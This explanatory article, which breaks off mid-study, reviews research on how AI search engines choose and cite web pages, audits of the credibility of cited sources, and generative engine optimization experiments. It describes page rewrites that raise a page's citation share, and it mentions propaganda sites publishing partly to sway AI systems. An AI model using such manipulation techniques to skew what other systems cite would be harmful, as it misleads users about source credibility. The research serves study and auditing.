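# Source credibility in AI search: which pages get cited, how the choice is manipulated, and what citation checks miss

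## How does AI search come to cite a page?

AI search, also known as generative search, retrieves web pages and writes one answer with citations instead of returning a ranked list of links. ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above the links on many Google result pages) work this way. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a Google estimate that AI Overviews alone reach more than 2 billion people. Deep research agents run many searches for one question and write a long report with citations. In each case, the citations are meant to let readers check the answer. How useful that check is depends on the credibility of each page, meaning how far it deserves to be believed on the point it is cited for.

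Suppose two people ask whether magnesium helps with sleep. One gets an answer that the evidence is weak, with a link to a national health agency. The other gets an answer that magnesium helps people fall asleep faster, with a link to the blog of a company that sells magnesium. Both answers represent their sources accurately, so a reader who checks them against the linked pages will find no mismatch. But the company profits from the claim, and its blog may offer no evidence beyond the company's word.

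### From question to citation

An answer has citations only if the system runs a search, and often it doesn't. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, gave GPT-4o an optional search tool and asked it for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. It ran no searches and got every one right. But not searching also led to an error on a trending topic, when the model was asked about the boxer Ricky Hatton's cause of death and answered that he was alive. Google shows AI Overviews on only some queries. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran a sample of real user queries in December 2025 and got AI Overviews on 51.5% of them. In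 the spring of 2026, Xu and colleagues got them on only 13.7% of trending queries, though on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

If a search runs, the system usually rewrites the question first. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might send a search partner the query "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", then send narrower queries based on the results. In Google's version, called query fan-out, a question about a lawn full of weeds can start parallel searches for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them.

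Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded this step in the data that ChatGPT's servers streamed to the browser between March and July 2026. In the runs where they could see the queries, neither GPT-5.3 Instant nor GPT-5.5 Instant searched for the user's question exactly as typed. For questions in Chinese, about two-thirds of runs searched only in English. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower setting, averaged almost 12 queries per answer over about three rounds of searching. A page therefore competes to match queries that the user never sees, sometimes in a different language from the question.

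The next step is retrieval, which fetches candidate pages before the system writes an answer. Google's AI features draw on its Search index, and a page qualifies only if Google has indexed it and could show it in ordinary results with a snippet (a short excerpt). Candidates far outnumber cited pages. For GPT-5.5 Instant, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 main candidates and between six and seven cited pages per run. The ratio is rough because the cited count includes supporting pages attached to a reference, which the user may never see separately.

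The engine then reorders the candidates, a step called reranking, and passes the top of the list to the language model. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, its context window, so a page that ranks too low drops out however good it is. The model may also receive only excerpts of the pages that get through. In the GPT-5.3 Instant data, more than four-fifths of the snippets attached to candidates were under 500 characters, or a few sentences. If the model works mainly from such excerpts, it may never receive much of the information a careful reader would use to judge a site, such as who publishes it and what they sell.

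Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links to its sentences. The steps can also repeat, with a new search after a first look at the results.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, condenses the sequence into an identity. For a given page and question:

Pr(cited) = Pr(search runs) × Pr(retrieved, given search) × Pr(cited, given retrieved)

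Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system runs a search 60% of the time when asked the magnesium question. The agency's page turns up in half of those searches, and the model cites it in 20% of the cases where it turns up, so the page is cited in 6% of answers (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2). The company blog turns up in only a fifth of searches, but it answers the question in its first line and the model cites it in 70% of the cases where it turns up, so the blog is cited in 8.4% of answers (0.6 × 0.2 × 0.7). The model cites the blog more often even though retrieval finds it less than half as often. A system can therefore be good at finding reliable pages and still cite them less often than other pages.

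The first factor is whether the AI searches at all, and overlooking it distorts measurements. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) repeatedly put consumer questions to ChatGPT in March 2026. They got no citations in 57.8% of the runs, which they attribute to ChatGPT not searching. A site that appeared in half of the remaining answers would have appeared in about 21% of all answers.

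### Three ways a citation can fail

The identity assumes that a page has to be retrieved before an answer can cite it. That assumption fails when a model writes a reference from memory, and the cited page may not exist. Even if the page exists, it may not support the sentence that cites it, or it may support the sentence but not be credible.

Invented pages are in principle the easiest failure to detect, but a broken link doesn't prove that the page was invented. Martinez describes an audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) in which 27.1% of cited addresses were inaccessible, removed or non-textual. That figure includes both dead pages and real videos, so it doesn't show how often pages were invented.

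There is better data on how often cited pages fail to support a claim. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and used an automated verifier to check each one against the pages cited for it. They classed 11.0% as unsupported: 4.1% conflicted with the cited text, and the other 7.0% were not addressed in the text they could retrieve. They also found that source quality and the fidelity of the claims were largely independent, so improving one would do little to improve the other.

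The remaining failure is citing bad evidence correctly, as in the magnesium blog example. Grossman and colleagues caught a real case in December 2025. Hours before Jake Paul was due to box Anthony Joshua, an AI Overview named Paul as the winner. Of the several sources it cited, only a Facebook post from a satirical sports account contained the claim. The post existed and supported the sentence, but it was a joke.

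The standard measures of citation quality, which come from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), do not register this kind of failure because of how they are defined. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. A citation that supports only part of a statement still counts towards precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.

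Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites two pages, each of which supports half of it. The second cites one irrelevant page, and the third cites nothing. Citations fully support one of the three sentences, so recall is 33%. Two of the three citations help support the sentence they are attached to, so precision is 67%.

The annotators counted a statement as supported if a reasonable listener would agree to it with the words "according to the cited pages" in front. They did not judge whether the cited pages were right, so an answer built entirely on the magnesium company's blog can score 100% on both measures.

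Liu and colleagues applied the measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, using 1,450 queries and human annotators. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that annotators found more helpful tended to have less accurate citations (a correlation of −0.96). They suggest this is probably because some engines copied closely from their sources, which keeps citations accurate but brings in irrelevant text. These figures are now out of date, and comparing them with the 11.0% for AI Overviews doesn't show a trend, because Liu and colleagues had people judge whole sentences while the AI Overviews study had software judge smaller claims.

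### Ordinary rankings do not carry over

Search engine optimization (SEO) means changing pages, or the links to them, so that they rank higher in ordinary search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is newer and means changing or publishing content so that AI search cites it or repeats what it says. Google tells site owners that SEO remains the right approach, because its AI features rely on its core ranking and quality systems. But the audits show that AI search follows the ordinary ranking more loosely than this suggests, so the credibility of its sources is not just a problem carried over from ordinary search.

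Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,706 queries in September 2025 and compared AI Overviews with Google's organic (unpaid) results. On average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews cited were absent from the organic top 10, and 27% from even the top 100. Xu and colleagues, using trending queries in 2026, found a lower share, 29.8%, missing from the first page. The two samples differ in date and kind of query, so the gap may not reflect any change at Google.

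Grossman and colleagues measured overlap page by page with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. The score ranges from 0 (no shared pages) to 1 (identical sets). Across 7,439 queries, AI Overviews and ordinary Google results averaged 0.18, or fewer than three shared pages when each list has around nine. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chatbot model with search attached, scored 0.16 against ordinary results and 0.11 against AI Overviews, although Google makes all three.

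ChatGPT's citations overlap even less with Google's results. Jiang and colleagues collected up to five pages of Google results for each question, about 43 links. These included 9.4% of the pages that GPT-5.3 Instant cited over 20 runs and 6.4% of those that GPT-5.5 Instant cited.

AI search also cites a different mix of sites than Google returns. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Navigating the Shift*, sorted the sources for 300 consumer-electronics queries by type. Most user-generated content, meaning pages that ordinary account holders can write or add to, such as forums, wikis and video sites, fell into their "social" category. That category made up 34% of Google's results but 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. The mix varies by engine and subject, and a different mix is not automatically less credible.

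Low overlap does not show that AI Overviews ignore Google's ranking, because the audits compare citations with the results for the query the user typed, while fan-out sends several other queries. A page that ranks first for "remove weeds without chemicals" may not appear in the results for the original lawn question. Xu and colleagues infer a source pool and a way of prioritizing sources that are distinct from Google's ranking algorithm, but rewritten queries could produce much of the same pattern, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Ordinary search engines also disagree with each other. When Grossman and colleagues compared Google with Bing on 100 queries, using a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, the two engines agreed less with each other than Google's results did with either of its AI products. The low overlap does mean that a page's position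 in ordinary results is a poor guide to whether an AI answer will cite it.

### The same question, asked again

AI search also cites different pages when the same question is repeated. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months in 2025, the two sets of pages from AI Overviews overlapped by 18%, compared with 45% for organic results. The web and the models may have changed in that time, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the turnover is due to chance.

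Repeating queries at short intervals can show how much results vary when little time has passed. Grossman and colleagues sent 100 queries twice at the same moment and got a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary Google results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Schulte and colleagues followed 32 Swiss-German prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode in early 2026. From one day to the next, the cited sources had an average similarity of 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject. Repeats within 24 hours gave nearly the same range, 0.32 to 0.43, so most of the day-to-day variation has little to do with the passing of a day. Similarity differed widely between engines, from 0.23 for ChatGPT to 0.51 for Gemini. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) used checksums of the cited pages to attribute the variation on three platforms to the engines and not to edits of the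 pages.

Some of the variation comes from retrieval. Over 20 runs of the same question, Jiang and colleagues found that 44.5% of GPT-5.5 Instant's candidate pages appeared only once, while 7.7% appeared in at least 14 runs. Sites recurred more reliably than individual pages. The writing stage adds more variation. *Ask Again* (2026) reports that answers with the same sources, and even the same search query, can list different items. In a test by Grossman and colleagues, small edits to a question, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark, changed the sources of AI Overviews about twice as much, proportionally, as they changed ordinary results.

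The answer can change along with the sources. Kirsten and colleagues asked questions that allow only a yes, no or mixed verdict, then repeated them five minutes later. With randomness set to zero on the engines that allow it, between 9% and 27% of the verdicts changed, depending on the engine. In one case, an AI Overview's answer to whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from no to yes. So the two people who asked about magnesium could have used the same engine on the same afternoon. For source audits, Schulte and colleagues advise running each prompt at least eight times. They based that figure on 32 prompts, so it is best treated as a starting point.

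## How credible are the pages that AI search cites?

An AI search engine can cite different pages each time it is asked the same question, so audits score hundreds or thousands of citations instead of relying on a single answer. In audits from 2025 and 2026, most of the pages with a credibility rating came from reputable sites, and at most a few percent came from sites known for false information. But these averages leave out the many pages without a rating, and bad sources are much more common on some topics than on others.

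### Ways of scoring a source

The easiest way to assess credibility is to rate whole domains. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades outlets for factual reporting, covers about 8,000 domains. Another score, PC1, combines several sets of expert and crowd ratings into one number from 0 to 1 for 11,520 domains. It is the first principal component of those ratings, meaning the weighted combination that captures the most variation in them. Reuters scores 1.000, the New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. With such a list, an auditor can score tens of thousands of citations by looking up their domains.

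The drawback of domain ratings is that nearly every page gets its site's grade. *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that YouTube was the domain Google's AI Overviews cited most for health questions in the United States. Hospitals and supplement sellers can both run YouTube channels. Domain ratings also ignore source suitability, which is whether a type of source is good enough for the subject of the question. A newspaper with an excellent record is a sound source for an election result but a weak one for a drug dose. These lists also concentrate on news, so they lack many of the shops, clinics and company blogs that AI search cites, probably including the magnesium seller's blog.

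Rubrics for single pages can separate a good page from a bad one on the same site. A person or a language model opens each page and checks, for example, whether it names an author, gives a date and lists its sources. But many of these checks cover only how a page presents itself, so a company blog can pass them even if its claims are false. Auditors also need the page's text, which they often can't get because the site blocks automated visits or the link leads to a video.

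Detectors of AI-written text only estimate, from the wording, whether a language model wrote a page. Both models and people can write accurate or false pages, so a positive result is at most a reason to look more closely.

### Four assistants and 100 disputed claims

Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, used domain ratings to test how assistants handle misinformation. They took 100 claims from fact-checking articles, most of them debunked, with 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters in various countries. They put each claim into six prompts, three written as a "fact-checker" who wants to know whether the claim is true and three as a "claim believer" who wants confirmation or more details. In the second half of 2025, they gave the 600 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5,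 Perplexity and Qwen Chat (from the Chinese company Alibaba) through the ordinary web interfaces with search switched on.

They then looked up the cited domains in Media Bias/Fact Check and added their own categories, which count government and research sites as credible and social media as mixed. The credible share is the fraction of cited sources with a rating that are rated "mostly factual" or better. The non-credible share is the fraction of the same sources that are satire or rated low or very low.

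| Assistant | Credible share | Non-credible share | Sources per chat | Chats citing a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |

The two shares don't add up to 100% because many sources fall in between. GPT-5 had the lowest credible share, but that doesn't mean over a quarter of its sources were bad.

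The credible share depends a lot on whether the auditor counts unrated pages. Suppose an answer cites six pages on credible sites, one on a low-rated site and three on unrated sites. The credible share is 86% (six of seven) if the auditor drops the unrated pages and 60% (six of ten) if the auditor keeps them. The true figure could be from 60% to 90%, depending on how many of the three unrated pages are credible. Vykopal and colleagues state that they dropped unrated domains, but the scoring formula in their appendix also gives such domains a value of zero, so the exact denominator is a little unclear. Qwen Chat cited the largest proportion of unrated sources, which makes its 80.0% harder to compare with the others.

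The choice of claims probably improved all four assistants' results, because every claim came from a published fact-check and so had at least one good page to find. The team reworded the claims to make the original articles harder to retrieve, and each assistant found those articles only two to five times. But fact-checking sites overall supplied 16% (Qwen Chat) to 35% (Perplexity) of all citations. A new rumor with no fact-check yet can create a data void (a query on which little reliable material exists), and the assistants might do worse there.

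How a user framed the claim made only a small difference. GPT-4o's non-credible share rose from 1.8% for fact-checkers to 2.7% for believers, but the confidence intervals overlap. Perplexity's fell slightly, from 0.8% to 0.6%.

The gap between two modes of GPT-5 was larger. In 58 of its 600 chats, the system switched to a slower "thinking" mode. The credible share was 85.8% in those chats and 69.8% in the rest, while the non-credible share was 0.4% and 2.2%, respectively. The extra reasoning may have led to better sources, but GPT-5 switched modes automatically and may have done so on claims for which good sources were easier to find. Separating the two explanations would require running the same prompts in both modes.

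### How a 2% share reaches 15% of chats

Only 2.0% of GPT-5's citations were to non-credible sources, but 15% of its chats cited a disinformation site. The second figure can be much higher because each chat has many citations. If bad sources were spread randomly, an assistant that cites 20 sources per chat, 2% of them bad, would cite at least one bad source in about a third of its chats (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). For Perplexity, with six sources per chat and a non-credible share of 0.7%, the same calculation gives 4%, close to the 3.5% observed. An assistant that cites more pages therefore exposes its users to more bad ones, even if the share of bad pages stays the same.

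GPT-5's figure is about half of what the random model predicts. One reason may be that the 2.0% applies only to rated sources, while the 20 sources per chat include unrated ones. Another is that bad sources are concentrated in certain chats. Across the four assistants, Vykopal and colleagues counted 337 citations of disinformation sites, including 129 in chats about the war in Ukraine and 33 in chats about health. With about 480 chats on each topic, that is roughly one citation for every four chats about the war and one for every 15 about health. They tied about three-quarters of the war citations to Russian propaganda outlets, some of which may publish partly to influence AI systems. Someone who asks mostly about the war would therefore see far more bad sources than the average user.

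Citing a non-credible source can be appropriate. GPT-5's most-cited non-credible domain was the Russian foreign ministry's, with 18 citations. The ministry is a suitable source for an answer that documents what Russia has claimed, but not for one that repeats the claim as fact. Counting cited domains doesn't show how an answer used the source.

To measure how much the answers relied on each kind of source, the team split each answer into factual statements, set aside those that only reported what others had claimed, and had a language model check the rest against the cited pages. Credible sources supported between 72% and 81% of the statements, depending on the assistant, and non-credible sources supported between 0.1% and 1.4%, so bad sources usually had little influence on the text. Qwen Chat was a partial exception. It seldom cited non-credible sources, but in the answers where it did,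 they supported about 60% of the factual statements. Its overall average was still only 1.0% because few of its answers cited such sources.

### AI Overviews compared with ordinary results

In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues used PC1 scores to compare the credibility of sources cited in Google's AI Overviews with that of the ordinary search results. The AI Overview sources averaged 0.732, higher than the 0.611 average for all the ordinary results on the first page. An earlier study by Aral, Li and Zuo had found the opposite, that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than traditional search does.

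But users don't read the whole first page, which had about 32 links in this sample. When the team compared AI Overviews query by query with only the top of the page, the advantage disappeared.

| Ordinary results included | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First 3 | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First 5 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First 10 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Full page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

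The AI Overview scores vary slightly between rows because each row covers only queries with at least one scored link on both sides. For someone who would have clicked one of the first few links, the Overview's sources are about as credible as those links, or slightly less so. The gap is large only when the Overview is compared with the full page.

Much of that gap comes from social platforms. Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites supplied 49.9% of first-page links but 14.2% of AI Overview citations. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that AI search tends to cite third-party media, such as news and review sites, rather than social posts and brands' own pages. But third-party media can have commercial interests too. A review site, for example, may earn a commission on the products it recommends.

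PC1 had ratings for only 60.4% of the AI Overview references and 48.6% of the first-page links. Most of the unrated pages were on social platforms or brands' own sites, such as nfl.com. If all the unrated pages scored 0, the average for AI Overviews would be 0.44, and if they all scored 1, it would be 0.84. For first-page links, the averages would be 0.30 and 0.81. Neither extreme is realistic, but the ranges overlap too much to tell from the ratings alone which set of pages is better overall.

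Xu and colleagues also showed that the result depends strongly on which domains are covered. They repeated the comparison three times, each time keeping only the domains that both PC1 and one other measure rate. On the domains shared with Media Bias/Fact Check, AI Overviews led by 0.133 in PC1 score. AI Overviews and ordinary search were nearly equal on the other two sets, with AI Overviews ahead by 0.008 on the domains shared with a list from Lasser and colleagues and by 0.005 on those shared with a measure that Burdisso and colleagues derived from hyperlinks between news sites. Only the set of domains changed between comparisons, not their PC1 scores. A plausible explanation is that the last two sets leave out the social platforms that lower the score of ordinary results.

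### Health questions, scored page by page

About half of the trending queries in the sample were about sports, so it gives little detail on health. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) ran 3,611 health questions through Google in September 2026 and got AI Overviews for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a set OpenAI built to test AI on realistic health conversations. The team compared the pages each Overview cited with the first five ordinary results, leaving out videos.

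They scored individual pages on six yes-or-no criteria taken from two established checklists for health websites. They checked whether each page identified a qualified author, gave its references, disclosed conflicts of interest and showed a date. They also checked whether a credentialed person or recognized institution stood behind the page, and whether it presented itself as a supplement to a doctor's advice. AI Overview sources did worse than the ordinary results on four of the six criteria and no better on the other two. The largest difference was in institutional or professional authority, which 59% of AI Overview sources and 64% of the ordinary results had. For disclosing conflicts of interest, the figures were 32% and 35%.

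These differences are small, and they partly reflect which publishers appear. The Cleveland Clinic supplied 8.0% of ordinary results but 4.7% of AI Overview citations, and Britain's National Health Service supplied 3.1% of the results and 1.5% of the citations. The commercial publishers WebMD and Healthline had slightly larger shares of the citations than of the results. The US National Institutes of Health supplied about 12% of both.

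On current evidence, AI Overviews cite slightly less credible sources than the results at the top of the page. Agnoli and colleagues contrast their result with that of Xu and colleagues, who found AI Overview sources more credible than the first page of results. But against only the first five results, Xu and colleagues also found AI Overview sources slightly less credible, so the two studies agree when the comparison group is the same.

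The health audit excluded YouTube, which *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* found to be the most-cited domain, and it could not retrieve most Reddit and Quora threads. An automated script scored the pages, and the team checked it against human judgments on only 29 pages, where the two agreed on 84% of judgments. Because the audit scored cited pages, it also could not assess the 9.4% of Overviews that cited no sources. That share rose to 17.6% for questions the team classed as high-risk, where readers may most need a source.

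It is also unclear how much the page criteria reveal about an answer's quality. The team had GPT-4.1 grade each Overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had listed at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made such a claim. The grades for accuracy and completeness had almost no relation to the sources' scores. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was −0.05 for the checklist on authorship, references, disclosure and dates, and 0.10 for the one on authority and the doctor's role. The team suggests that consumer health sites and blogs often name their writers whether or not the information is right. Overviews without citations also did about as well as those with them, so the model may have relied partly on what it learned in training.

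### A rubric for any subject

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, extended page scoring beyond health. They took 100 questions from five existing datasets, covering shopping, factual claims, multi-step research, debates and community questions. They then collected 3,996 cited pages from 12 systems: eight language models with search, Google, and three search tools built for AI systems (Exa, Tavily and Gensee). Each page gets a score from 1 to 5 on eight metrics. Three concern its content:

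- relevance to the question
- factual accuracy, including whether the page backs up its claims
- neutrality of tone

The other five concern its background and presentation:

- freshness
- accountability of the author
- transparency about the owner
- reputation of the domain
- clarity of the layout

The content metrics count one and a half times as much as the others, and the total is scaled to a maximum of 100. GPT-5 came first with 89.1, followed by Grok-4.1-Fast with 83.4 and Gensee with 81.8. Google's ordinary results came seventh with 79.9, and Tavily was last with 78.3.

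A page can get a high total without giving evidence for its claim. Suppose, as an invented example, that the magnesium seller's blog answers the question directly (5 for relevance), gives no evidence for a plausible claim (3 for accuracy) and is openly promotional but not misleading (3 for neutrality). It is up to date (5), names an author with some credentials (4), states clearly who owns it (5), has a middling reputation (3) and is easy to read (5). Its total is 81, higher than the average for seven of the 12 systems. The blog gains points for disclosing its owner, but the total doesn't show that the owner profits from the claim. Readers would have to check the separate scores to see that the evidence is weak.

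GPT-5's lead is large enough to be fairly convincing, but the order of the other tools is much less certain. Two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand, and a language model scored the rest using examples from those 45. The team then measured the model's error on the same 45 pages, which may make it look more accurate than it would be on new ones. Even so, the model's scores differed from the human grades by an average of 0.37 to 0.91 points on the five-point scale, depending on the metric, while only about a quarter of a point separates second place from last. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of pages, but a consistent preference for certain kinds of pages would not. One of the authors is also affiliated with the company that makes Gensee, the tool in third place.

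Jin and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of the model and the search tool. They tested two versions of DeepSeek, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and paired each with the search tools Gensee and Tavily. The version without reasoning scored 76.0 with Gensee and 70.1 with Tavily, while the reasoning version scored 74.1 with Gensee and 75.8 with Tavily. They conclude that good search can substitute for advanced reasoning and even outperform it.

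The data support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Either a better search tool or a reasoning model raised the score by almost six points over the weakest combination. But the claim that search outperformed reasoning rests on a difference of 0.2 points. The totals in this test also don't use the main ranking's weights. With those weights, the same eight metrics give 85.4 for the plain model with Gensee and 85.6 for the reasoning model with Tavily, which reverses the order. The better tool was Gensee, so an independent test with other tools would be more persuasive.

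### Pages written by AI

These scores don't measure whether a person wrote the page. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which cited 26,266 different pages in their answers. Text could be extracted from 19,154 of those pages, and Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 3,056 of them (16.0%) as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated. Copilot had the highest share at 27.8%, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%).

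The 16.0% is a share of only the pages that Pangram classified. The share of all cited pages would be 11.6% if none of the unclassified 27% were AI-generated, and 38.7% if all of them were. Many of the unclassified links led to PDFs, images or videos, so they may differ from the rest. The study's breakdown by topic uses all cited pages as the denominator, so its figures should be compared with 11.6%, not 16.0%. Health had the highest share of AI-generated pages, at 16.3%, compared with 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics, but the environment had the largest number of them.

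The 16.0% is probably too low because the detector, Pangram, misses some AI-generated text. It made no mistakes on 200 texts that people had written before 2022 and 200 that the researchers generated with recent models, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among those cited and never flagged human writing, the true share would be about 23% (16.0 ÷ 0.686). This estimate also assumes that all 105 articles were AI-generated and that the cited pages resemble them, both of which are hard to check.

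False alarms could have made the estimate too high. Some of the flagged pages were on US government sites, including the National Institutes of Health's archive of research papers. These pages might have been flagged by mistake, or they might be papers whose authors used AI to polish their English, or text that a model wrote entirely. Allaham and Diakopoulos could not tell which, and they found no statement about the use of AI on the 200 flagged pages they checked. They also did not test whether the flagged pages were less accurate than the others.

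Blocking a list of bad domains would not remove many of these flagged pages. They came from 1,754 domains, two-thirds of which had only one flagged page. The 35 domains with the most flagged pages accounted for about a quarter of the total, but these included Reddit, government sites and large newspapers, which a search engine could hardly block outright.

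## What makes an engine cite one page rather than another?

Audits show which pages AI search cites, but not why it cites those pages rather than others. To find out why, researchers change a page and check whether the engine treats it differently. Most of these experiments come from work on generative engine optimization (GEO). The results suggest that a page is most likely to be cited if it ranks high in the engine's own search and answers the question directly, both of which it can do without being credible.

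### The experiment behind "up to 40%"

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *GEO* and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. They collected 10,000 queries, ranging from real Bing and Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college, and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. For each of the 1,000 queries in their test set, they picked one of the five pages at random and had a language model rewrite it. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote an answer with citations from all five pages, and they compared the chosen page's share of the answer before and after the rewrite.

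Their main measure of that share is position-adjusted word count. A page gets credit for the words in each sentence that cites it, and earlier sentences count for more because people are more likely to read them:

score = Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/n) ÷ (total words in the answer)

The sum runs over the sentences that cite the page. |s| is the number of words in a sentence, pos(s) is its position in the answer, and n is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites several pages, its word count is divided equally among them. The scores are then rescaled to total 100 across all the pages.

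Suppose an answer about magnesium and sleep has three sentences. The first has 12 words and cites a health agency, the second has 20 words and cites a magnesium seller's blog, and the third has 16 words and cites both, so they split its words equally. The weights for the three positions are 0.72, 0.51 and 0.37. The agency scores 11.6 (12 × 0.72 + 8 × 0.37) and the blog scores 13.2 (20 × 0.51 + 8 × 0.37). Dividing each score by the total gives the agency 47% of the answer and the blog 53%. If the first two sentences swapped places, the blog's share would rise to about two-thirds.

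| Change to the page | Score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | – |
| Added quotations | 27.2 | +41% |
| Added statistics | 25.2 | +31% |
| More fluent text | 24.7 | +28% |
| Added references to sources | 24.6 | +27% |
| Added technical terms | 22.7 | +18% |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | +14% |
| More authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% |
| Added unusual words | 20.5 | +6% |
| Added keywords from the query | 17.7 | −8% |

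The paper's often-repeated claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%" comes from its result for added quotations. An equal share among five pages would be 20%, so the average page rewritten this way went from about a fifth of the answer to just over a quarter. Martinez points out that this doesn't mean 40% more clicks or a 40% better chance of being retrieved. Aggarwal and colleagues gave the model the page directly, so the experiment couldn't show whether a search would have found it. A smaller test on Perplexity had the same limitation. Martinez reports that the team uploaded the pages as files and that adding quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

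Because the shares add up to a fixed total, one page can gain only if another loses. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the share of the page Google had ranked fifth rose by 115.1% on average, while the top-ranked page's share fell by 30.3%. They see this as a chance for small sites to compete with large ones. But a poor page in fifth place could also benefit at the expense of a better one above it.

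### Smaller gains in a broader test

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested most of the same rewrites, plus two new methods, on more than 1,900 queries. The queries covered six domains: retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. The team measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a statistically significant improvement. (The results table lists ten methods instead of nine, which would make 60 combinations, but still only three successes.)

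All three successes were in retail or video games and came from the two new methods. The first combines the other rewrites, and the second puts a summary at the top of the page. The largest gain was about a third of a place. No method helped with web questions, news or debates, and none helped in any domain with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Moving an unedited page to the top of the list that GPT-4o-mini received had a much larger effect, from 0.70 places for news to 2.77 for retail.

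These results conflict less with those of Aggarwal and colleagues than they seem to, because a page can take up more of an answer without the model citing it any earlier. The position-adjusted scores in the earlier paper rose for eight of the nine rewrites, although Puerto and colleagues argue that they show a general decrease. The different measures, models and questions are therefore a better explanation for the differing results.

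Puerto and colleagues then let more of the competing pages use the same method. The average gain fell steadily and approached zero when all of them used it. A reliable publisher that ignores GEO could therefore lose places to its rivals.

### Rewriting can make a page harder to find

Both experiments skipped retrieval, where a rewrite can backfire. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a complete search system, using 171,003 web pages and 2,700 queries. The system finds 100 passages by matching words, reranks them with a language model and passes the top ten to GPT-5-mini, which writes the answer. For each query, the team chose one page that had reached GPT-5-mini, had a model rewrite it without seeing the query, put the new version back into the collection and ran the search again.

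The table shows averages over ten rewriting methods. The structural fields are the title, description, headings and the machine-readable labels that search engines use to interpret a page.

| Part rewritten | In top 20 after retrieval | In top 10 after reranking | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Structural fields | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |

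Rewriting the body text hurt pages at every stage. Some rewrites replaced common words with rare ones, such as "eating" with "alimentary routines", so the page no longer matched the words people search for. Others made the page much longer, which diluted its key terms. Even adding statistics, one of the best methods in the original experiment, lowered the citation rate by a relative 4%.

The losses may be smaller in practice. Every page started in the top ten after reranking, so the share in the top ten could only fall, and even a harmless edit might have pushed some pages out. The relative loss at retrieval also varied with the search method. It was 9% with word matching, 5% with a hybrid method and 2% with a method that compares meanings.

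Publishers can still gain an advantage from GEO if they take the whole process into account. Kim and colleagues designed a method that puts key terms in the structural fields and the main claim at the start of the body text. It raised the citation rate from 50% to 58%.

### Two versions of the same page

After retrieval, the model still has to choose which of the pages it receives to cite. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) studies this choice. The team, at the software company Sprinklr, took 100 product reviews and replaced the brand and publisher names with invented ones. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of versions that differed in only one of 18 factors, such as whether the review gave a price. Each of six models received the two versions as its only search results, and the team recorded which one it cited first. They ran 252,000 trials, showing the versions in both orders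 except when testing order itself.

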